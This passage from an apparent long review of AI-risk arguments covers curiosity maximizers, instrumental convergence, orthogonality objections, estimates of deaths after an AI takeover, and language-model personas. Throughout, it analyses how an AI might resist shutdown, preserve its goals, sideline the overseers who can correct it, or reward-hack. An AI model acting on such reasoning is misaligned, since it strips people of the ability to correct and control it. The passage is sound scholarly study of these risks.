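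Leaving society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. The system could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. If it could answer its questions with cruder simulations that took fewer resources, it would use those. In the computer game SimCity, for example, the simulated residents have little more than traffic preferences. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

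Only knowledge has final value for a curious system, though Musk's plan seems to give people a place in the objective. People have instrumental value as a source of knowledge, so they are more like the pi calculator's helpers than like the people on the drip. Their position is even less secure than the helpers', because a source of knowledge becomes less useful as the system learns from it. If the system learned half as much from each century of observing people as from the one before, it would learn about a thousandth as much from the eleventh century as from the first. By then, to use one of Alexander's examples, it might learn more by replacing people with intelligent lizard-people.

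The outcome also depends on how the system measures what is interesting. Alexander points out that random noise is more complex than people by some mathematical definitions. In a string of letters and spaces drawn at random, each character carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary printed English carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A system that maximized information per letter would therefore choose random text over any novel.

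Other definitions of curiosity lead to different disasters. A system whose goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system could empty the solar system so that there were no positions left to learn. A system curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate the world. In training, both systems might search for lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, so their developers couldn't tell them apart from the system they wanted.

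In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object more briefly that healthy, happy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. They also doubt that xAI could build a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

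Musk said in 2025 that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He had tried changing its instructions without success, and blamed the underlying model. He planned to train later versions on data with the contaminating material removed, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to work. These remarks concern how to make an AI truthful, not the objection about what a truth-seeking superintelligence would do with people. Grok's behavior doesn't answer that objection either, but xAI's trouble controlling a chatbot is a reason to doubt that the company could give a superintelligence any chosen objective.

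Alexander would rather have companies build AI that follows orders. Musk could order an obedient system to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. A system made curious from the start might not stop when told. Obedience would make premise 5 false, at least for whoever gives the orders. Alexander also sees little evidence for the flip that Musk fears, and notes that a curious system could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

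### Why survival is a poor test of safety

The pleasure maximizer could keep every person alive, and the curious system might keep a breeding population in tanks. Humanity would survive in both cases, so an estimate of the probability of extinction leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

Clark considers a milder case, in which the system's objective really does require human welfare. Such a system can't gain by killing the people whose welfare it counts, but it may gain by sidelining the few who can overrule it. A hundred officials and engineers account for a tiny part of the welfare of eight billion people, and the system might not have to make even those hundred unhappy. Everyone could be healthy and comfortable but unable to change how the system treats them. The objective would count this as a loss only if it gave weight to people having a real say. A better test of safety is therefore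 whether people can still refuse what the system offers and correct the system when it is wrong.

### Do most goals favor seizing power?

These examples start from particular objectives, but Bostrom claims more broadly that a very wide range of objectives would give a system reasons to take resources and remove threats. J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that this is mostly false.

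He first separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk if it stopped to develop advanced technology.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. Every complete way the world could turn out has a number for how much she wants it, and no outcome is expected to score higher than another. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If she has only two options, such as seizing the world's resources or leaving them alone, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

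With more options, some biases appear. One is toward acts with predictable results. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of act A has this standard deviation:

σ × √(Σ P(s | A)²)

The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ, and that of an act with four equally likely outcomes has a standard deviation of σ/2. Because its expected utility varies more, the predictable act is more often the best option and also more often the worst.

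Sia also tends to choose acts that may give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, there is a four-in-five chance that she won't take the first.

She tends to keep her present desires for a similar reason. Suppose she can choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change her desires so that she will choose *a*. She compares three outcomes: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with her new ones. If all three scores come from the same distribution, changing her desires leads to the best outcome only one time in three.

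Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Even a bias toward having more choices can endanger Sia herself. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette lets her choose again. If she commits to a plan in advance, she will usually play roulette, because many more plans begin that way. A bias also doesn't have to make any particular act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion favor round numbers, but they are still unlikely to say 500 million.

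This result weakens the inference from "its goals could be anything" to "it will probably seize resources". It applies less to a paperclip maximizer, which always prefers more paperclips and can usually make more with extra steel and energy. Sia's desires, by contrast, have no pattern, so she may love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. Clark replies to Gallow that shutdown threatens a goal that requires continued operation, however common or rare such goals are. Clark concedes that this shows there is an incentive, but not how strong it is.

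Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents that pursue power may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A one-value optimizer has none of these values, so the example gives no reason to expect restraint from it. But the example does show that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why a real system would have only one value.

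Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They studied simple decision problems in which an agent moves between states and each state has a reward. They take any set of rewards, shuffle them among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favor each move. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many favor the move that leaves more options open as favor the alternative. An agent that has been switched off has no options left, so most reward functions favor staying on.

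Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move around forever counting sheep but can never leave. Because Dreamland offers the most options, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there, so developers could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off, then counting options is a poor way to predict what sophisticated agents do, including whether they will resist being switched off.

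He also doubts that we can learn what an agent might easily have wanted by shuffling its rewards. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more criminal value functions without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, we can't infer how often training will produce a harmful objective from the number of possible harmful objectives.

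Some philosophers question other parts of instrumental convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. Even if they are right, an optimizer as defined here would resist a change of goal, because it would use its current goal to judge the change before it happened. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

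### Would it spare people because they cost so little?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a system that has taken control and no longer needs people might still let them live. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024) summarizes his disagreement with Soares and compares the kindness he has in mind to how people are somewhat nice to animals. Christiano thinks people devote well over a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures, and that an AI could spare us while being far less generous than that.

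Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and we are at least slightly kind. Christiano argues that a mind with many preferences has many chances to include a kind one. AI systems also learn from kind people and receive rewards for seeming kind, so he sees no reason to be confident that they will be much less kind than we are. He still thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, partly because many could die in the conflict.

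Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very weak motive might be enough for it to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or expect someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing them.

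Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a weak motive would fail to save people at about 20 percent. It could fail if the AI were very impatient or locked in a race with other AI systems. The AI might also never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organizations. People could die for other reasons too, since killing them might make a takeover easier. Altogether, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is about half:

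0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

A strict one-value optimizer would not spare people out of kindness. If their lives added nothing to its score, it would not give up any of that score to keep them alive unless someone else rewarded it for doing so. Soares doubts that such a reward would keep anyone alive, because the system could scan people's brains, kill them, and keep the scans in case it met aliens willing to buy them.

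A system that gives people some weight may not spare them either. Suppose it values both paperclips and human lives and could eventually make 10³⁰ paperclips. If sparing everyone meant giving up a billionth of those paperclips, it would lose 10²¹, or 125 billion for each of eight billion people. It would accept that loss only if it valued a life at more than 125 billion paperclips, or if additional paperclips mattered less to it once it had a great many. Greenblatt's argument works best for systems that care about the share of paperclips they lose rather than the number.

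Soares grants that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in just the right way. But he thinks most ways of satisfying preferences would be bad for us. If the AI just granted wishes, perhaps only people who wished very carefully would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than just give it what it wanted. An AI might similarly try to change us. Soares expects people to end up dead, but isn't sure he would put the probability above 90 percent.

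Yudkowsky agrees with Soares. He argues in an essay that superintelligences will not leave even a little sunlight for Earth, although it receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the basic reasoning but put the chance of even a weak motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 percent. Nobody has observed an AI in this position, so these probabilities are mostly informed guesses.

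Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do about AI, because the survivors would have lost control of the future anyway. An AI with only a weak motive to keep them alive might still boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and keep only digital copies, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

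## Would a superintelligence see that its goal is worthless?

According to Premise 1, a system's ability and its goals can vary independently. Many people find this hard to believe about a paperclip maximizer. They think a system clever enough to overpower humanity should also notice that paperclips aren't worth the trouble, or at least that its makers never wanted so many.

### A machine both brilliant and stupid

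Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story of the computer that puts everyone on a dopamine drip contradicts itself. To be unstoppable, the computer has to understand people very well, yet it concludes that being good to people could mean forcing on them something they violently oppose. If a colleague proposed rewiring everyone's brains so that they were happiest sitting in bottles, he says, we would doubt their sanity. Loosemore doesn't see why the same proposal from a machine should be a sign of superintelligence.

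Loosemore's argument requires only that the machine know it can be wrong, not that it share our morals. It knows that its concepts are vague, that its evidence is uncertain and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. When its programmers tell it that the drip is a design error, they give it evidence that its reasoning has failed. A machine that ignored them would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore thinks people imagine such machines because they picture AI as a logic engine with explicit goal statements. He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of that kind, whereas seven billion human minds worked by letting many weak constraints settle each decision together. He expects that even a badly designed logic engine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to work more like a human mind.

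The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios self-refuting because they need an AI "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He regards balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, responds to Stuart Russell, who asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system decided to restore preindustrial carbon dioxide levels by eliminating people. Mitchell doubts that such a system could exist because she believes general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, although she admits that she can't prove it.

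The usual reply is that the machine could understand its makers perfectly and still have no motive to do what they meant. Suppose a hospital manager asks two systems for a shorter waiting list for knee operations. The first system's objective is to do what she means, and the second's is to shorten the list. Both know that she wants the patients treated and would be horrified if anyone simply deleted names, but the second system deletes them anyway.

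Loosemore's point about fallibility applies to mistakes about how to reach an objective. A paperclip maximizer should listen to engineers who warn that its new furnace will explode, because an explosion would reduce the number of paperclips it could make. The engineers might also object that they never wanted so many paperclips. They may well be right, but this gives the maximizer no reason to expect fewer paperclips from its plan. Their objection would be evidence of a mistake only if its objective already referred to what they wanted.

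Pinker himself makes much the same distinction when he argues against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate us, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to respect people's intentions.

Mitchell's version is harder to answer this way, because she denies that a system's ability can be independent of its values. Current AI systems do show that a machine can be very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that exceed human performance on advanced mathematics problems but sometimes fail at elementary-school ones. These are failures of skill, however, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

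Loosemore also suggests adding code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and objected that a system told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. In a longer version of his paper, Loosemore answers that a machine required to ask before acting would have to ask about the rewiring too. He adds that it would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency above asking, and they could easily rank it lower. He is right that a rule to ask first is safer than a goal of maximizing approval. But the safety would come from a rule that the designers had successfully built in, which is compatible with premise 1.

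### Goals given in ordinary language

Many of these stories imagine a programmer who writes a formula and a machine that follows it to the letter. People now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the system works out what they mean. Thorstad argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand morality and instructions so poorly that people would have to write its goals as formulas. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models consistently show a strong understanding of morality and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded request.

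*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on dilemmas from science fiction, argues that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. The paper also used a language model to analyze why fictional machines behave unethically, and attributed 14.8 percent of their bad decisions to misinterpreted directives and only 0.5 percent to a lack of empathy. A machine that understood instructions well would avoid many of the disasters in fiction, but a paperclip maximizer can endanger its makers even if it understands what they meant.

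Loosemore's objection is strongest against a system whose objective is to do what the speaker meant. Better understanding would make such a system more helpful, and it would never cook the family cat to fulfill a request for protein. Its designers would only have to give it a reliable motive to follow the intended meaning. That is a much smaller task than writing down everything people value, most of which the system could work out for itself.

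They would still have to succeed at that task. A user's request is an input to the system and doesn't set its objective, which is whatever training led it to pursue. Suppose training led it to pursue high ratings from users. It would understand each request correctly, then give the answer that users would rate highest. This would usually be the answer they wanted, but not when they couldn't tell a correct answer from one that only looked correct. If the system later became superintelligent, it could explain exactly how its training should have gone, but it would have no reason to wish the training had gone that way.

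A system that takes requests in ordinary language could therefore still understand a request without being motivated to fulfill it. But the prediction of disaster is weaker, because it can no longer depend on the system misreading the request and must instead show that training would produce the wrong motive. Whether learning from human text also gives a system human motives is a separate question. Thorstad accepts that goals may go wrong to some degree in unfamiliar environments, and that wrong goals could be hard to detect, since a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by telling them.

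### Would useful values appear on their own?

Another objection is that a superintelligence would acquire some of the missing values because it needs them. Without curiosity it would never learn enough to become powerful, and without boredom it would keep repeating its first success. Calculation might not be a good substitute for curiosity, because nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee. For example, someone who digs up an oddly colored patch of ground just to see what is there may find buried treasure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story separates intelligence from values.

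Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that there are many ways to get the practical benefits that people get from curiosity. One is to estimate the *value of information*. Bostrom explains that in formal models, this is the expected result of the best decision with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer can use a familiar alloy that yields 100 paperclips, or a new one that is equally likely to yield 160 or 20. The new alloy's expected yield is 90, so without a test the system uses the familiar one and gets 100. With a test, it uses the new alloy if the result is good and the familiar one otherwise:

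0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130

The test is worth 30 paperclips, so the system will run it if doing so means giving up fewer than 30. Information that could never change a decision is worth nothing to the system. A person might love to know how extinct birds sang, but the paperclip maximizer would try to find out only if the answer could affect how many paperclips it makes.

A superintelligence could handle unforeseeable discoveries by noticing that odd things have often turned out to matter, and setting aside some time to investigate them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such a mind might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but check discolored ground only when this took little effort. It might also do better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People long thought an angry Thor was a great explanation for lightning, and students today are often bored by the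 mathematics of the real explanation.

Like the search for better ways to make paperclips, this kind of investigation stops when there is little left to gain. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy in its first million years trying every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

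Telling the system how enjoyable curiosity is would not help, because it doesn't base its decisions on enjoyment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adopting curiosity to taking a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you need to get in, and the pill might leave you opening and closing them all day instead of going shopping.

This reply shows that a superintelligence could manage without curiosity, but a trained system might still have it. If training rewarded a system for investigating things, it might come to value investigation for its own sake, as people did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility for language models. They add that an AI with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But that seems likely only if the system values discovery as a means to something else. If it valued discovery for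 its own sake, giving up that value would be a loss by its present standards, so it would have a reason to keep the value.

Some values may also be more likely to appear than others. Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50 percent, though they would not be shocked if it did. They think pleasure and consciousness might be crude solutions to problems that many kinds of mind face, whereas humor depends much more on the details of human history.

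The evolutionary argument is more convincing for living things than for machines. Bostrom expects that even a space alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it evolved, but he sees no reason why an artificial mind must. An intelligent system may need some values to decide what is worth learning, but wanting paperclips can serve that purpose. Curiosity alone would not make people safe either, as Alexander's objections to Musk's plan show.

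### A system that rewards itself

Telmo Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, expects the paperclip maximizer to eventually stop making paperclips. A superintelligence could get past any barrier that people put around its utility function. It could then give itself the highest possible score without doing any work, and would have no reason to do anything else.

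His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered blocks in a three-by-three grid. The system has to put the blocks in order in as few moves as possible. If S is the state of the grid and n is the number of steps so far, its utility function is:

u(S) = 100 − n if the blocks are in order  
u(S) = −n otherwise

From the starting position in his example, the fastest solution takes two moves and scores 98. But suppose the system can also rewrite its utility function so that every state scores infinity. No solution to the puzzle can beat that, so it makes the change and leaves the blocks where they are. Menezes thinks the same would happen to any sufficiently intelligent system that people had designed. Evolved systems would be different, because natural selection would eliminate those that stopped trying to survive.

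The argument depends on which utility function the system uses to judge the change. Menezes has it compare 98 under the old function with infinity under the new one, but the system still has the old function when it decides. If rewriting takes one step and leaves the blocks out of order, the result scores −1 under the old function. A system whose goal is to put the blocks in order will therefore solve the puzzle, even if it can rewrite that goal.

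Omohundro argued that agents protect their present goals. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a pill that would make you care about nothing except tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would be glad you had and would beg not to change back, but that is no reason to take it now.

An agent might still change its goals if doing so served the goals it already has. Bostrom lists several such cases. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that took up too much storage. Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer kidnapped by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The kidnapper threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips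 if the captive adopts its goal. The captive agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

Menezes's conclusion fits a system whose goal concerns a signal rather than the world. If a system's only goal is to have the highest possible number in some part of its memory, it has no reason to move the blocks once it can write the number there directly. Training with numerical rewards could conceivably produce either kind of goal, so his argument may be right about some systems.

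Those systems could still be dangerous. Suppose the number can't go above 1, and the system wants the largest possible total over time. If it adds 1 every second, it scores ten times as much in a thousand years as in a hundred. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off and to secure enough electricity to keep running. It becomes inert only if its score can't rise and nothing can threaten it.

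Menezes also thinks a system could be dangerous before it reaches that point. His "protection limit" is the level of intelligence needed to defeat the best human safeguards, and he thinks the familiar risks apply to systems between human level and that limit. Better safeguards would raise this limit and so keep a system dangerous for longer. A system might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to reward itself, and that process could produce rivals that fought to survive.

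### Two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Cannon argue that the argument that superintelligence could lead to disaster uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control assumes *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. People can also reflect on their goals and change them for moral reasons, and Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence that surpasses us at everything wouldn't surpass us at this too.

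Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a Go-playing program. Believers in the usual argument expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not to conclude that killing everyone is bad or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can step back from the game and decide that an enjoyable afternoon matters more than winning. A system that could think beyond the game about its electricity supply should be able to do the same.

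Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider all these thoughts, but points out that a more intelligent mind also rejects more false ones. It would be less likely than we are to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" to a superintelligence, then it would reject the thought that killing everyone is bad as false, as long as the number of wins stayed the same. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

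This makes the line much less arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ considers its electricity supply because losing power would affect its games. To decide that Go doesn't matter, it would have to care about something else. The adult who lets a child win already cares about the child's enjoyment and weighs it against winning.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and find a better one. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his critics dispute.

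Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They doubt only that it would be a general superintelligence. The five premises require a system that is good at prediction, planning and persuasion, whether or not it counts as a general superintelligence.

### Could moral truth change its goal?

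Häggström assumes in his reply that a superintelligence has no standard except its own goal. Moral realists believe there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, AI systems and people have a decent chance of agreeing about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then act on those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

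It seems reasonable to expect a more intelligent mind to know more about morality. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But these thinkers were human and presumably had some sympathy for others to begin with, so their example tells us little about how intelligence would affect a mind without any.

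Häggström argues that moral truth would stop a paperclip maximizer only if three things hold. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that knows it must be moved to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. If each part were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the combination would be about 34 percent likely. Häggström is skeptical of the combination but can't rule it out. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it, and he estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 percent.

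Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at predicting events and making plans. Similarly, a superintelligence might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. It might also have another desire strong enough to override the motivation those truths provide. Dung also rejects the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, and argues that its defenders misunderstand what follows if moral judgments motivate people.

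A superintelligence that did follow the true morality might still kill us. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which probably wouldn't be human brains. For designers who could choose the system's values, he suggested a compromise of keeping the Milky Way for people and other animals and devoting the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. Müller and Cannon see some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it. They think that if this view were true, it would be odd to call extinction a "risk", though people who want to survive might still call it one.

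None of these objections shows that an intelligent system with a worthless goal is impossible. But premise 1 claims only that such a system is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people often defend this claim and then reason as if they had shown that such systems are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the more modest conclusion that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare, so nobody should be extremely confident about the system's behavior before releasing it.

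Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that reflection might lead superintelligent systems toward one of several stable goals, depending on the goals they started with. This is a middle position between the view that goals are completely independent of intelligence and the view that every intelligent mind accepts a single moral truth. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a system's final goal than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they would still need to work out which starting goals lead to good final ones before the system became too powerful to correct.

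## Do AI systems trained on human behaviour have a single value?

Premise 2, that a capable optimizer takes whatever action best serves its objective, matters only if a superintelligence would be an optimizer. The most widely used AI systems today are language models, which learned much of what they do by imitating human writing. Nobody gave them a utility function, and many researchers doubt that they have anything like one.

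### How developers make a language model

The first stage, pre-training, is imitation learning. Developers run the model on billions of documents, and it predicts each word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. To write, the finished model picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. In an early 2026 podcast, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes puts the amount of training data at tens of thousands of human lifetimes.

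Predicting a story well requires tracking what its characters want. In an example story from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Linda asks David for a reference, and he writes a lukewarm one to protect his own ambitions. Anthropic compares a pre-trained model to an author, and calls the characters the model can simulate *personas*.

Developers then train the model to be a useful assistant. They start by showing it good answers that people have written, which is still imitation. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer, or on a program that checks the result, such as whether a math answer is correct or a piece of software runs. Unlike imitation, which pushes the model toward what a person would have done, training on checked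 results pushes it toward anything that passes the check.

### Many values and no single goal

In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that predictions of disaster assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of the essay, quotes this passage. Amodei thinks models inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from pre-training, and that later training mostly selects among personas instead of creating a new goal. A persona includes many concerns. For example, an assistant with the persona of a considerate travel agent will avoid booking a cheap flight at four in the morning, even if the customer mentioned only the price.

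The review also quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals a system has makes no difference. He gives the example of a system with a thousand strange goals, and says he uses a single goal only because it is easier to explain.

Yudkowsky is right that a variety of motives alone wouldn't protect anyone. But Amodei's models get their motives from people, so they differ from that system in what they value, and perhaps also in how hard they pursue it. If their motives include most of what people care about, premise 3 is false of them. If they don't push any motive to its limit, they aren't optimizers and premise 2 doesn't apply to them.

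The review predicts that the difference will disappear. It describes a model's psychological complexity as a way of coping with limited ability, and predicts that a sufficiently advanced system will act almost optimally, as people do when they master a narrow field. The comparison supports only part of this prediction, because a chess grandmaster makes fewer mistakes than a beginner but doesn't care about fewer things.

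Amodei expects some of a model's behavior to be focused and persistent, and some to be destructive. He thinks a capable system that combined the two would be dangerous if people couldn't control it well. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select a helpful persona fairly easily, but calls the theory of personas an incomplete account of current and future AI behavior.

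### Could a system work with only one goal?

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a single goal would make a system less intelligent, because intelligent action requires ignoring almost everything. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in about 30⁶⁰ (4 × 10⁸⁸) ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could score them all, so something has to pick out the few worth considering.

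Heylighen thinks values act as a filter in living things. Pain, taste and fear each draw attention to a few features of the world that matter for survival. Language models acquire a similar filter from human text. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people would continue it. If it is asked to design a factory that maximizes paperclip production, it will generate plausible next steps, which don't include feeding people into the machines.

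To get a paperclip maximizer, a developer would have to force the model to reject every consideration except paperclips. Heylighen expects this to make it less flexible and creative, even at making paperclips. It would also lose the filter that normally narrows its search. This problem would be worst for a broad instrumental goal such as removing all obstacles, because the list of obstacles is endless, including hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. The remedies also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but adds to the rust. Heylighen concludes that such a system is astronomically unlikely to become able to exterminate humanity.

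This argument shows that no system can find the best possible plan, but a system could defeat people with a plan that was only better than theirs. Stockfish can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either, yet it beats every human player while pursuing one goal, because it is good at estimating which moves are worth examining. A sense of what is relevant can serve very different final values, as when a burglar and a locksmith both notice a weak lock.

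An optimizer also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles. Suppose termites would reduce a factory's expected output by 0.01 percent, while the owners' ability to switch the optimizer off would reduce it by 10 percent. The optimizer has a reason to address the owners first, and it may never address the termites.

Heylighen adds that AI has no inborn drive to survive or dominate, because natural selection didn't produce it. If a data center lost power, the model running there would do nothing to restore it. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will be ambitious in the way animals and dictators are, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument about a chess robot that resists being switched off without any such drive.

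Heylighen's argument best describes models that choose their steps mainly because people would find them plausible. But he also warns that strong pressure to maximize one measure leads to reward hacking, and developers already train models with rewards for measured results. Whether future systems will fit his description therefore depends on how much of their behavior comes from imitating people and how much from such rewards.

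### Models have behaved better than many people feared

Developers have used more and more reinforcement learning in recent years. According to the traditional argument, this stronger optimization pressure on imperfect proxies should have made models less and less aligned with people's intentions. Optimists reply that models have become better at following their developers' intentions. They think a model learns what good behavior is during pre-training, so later training only has to encourage it, and each well-behaved model can then help developers align the next one.

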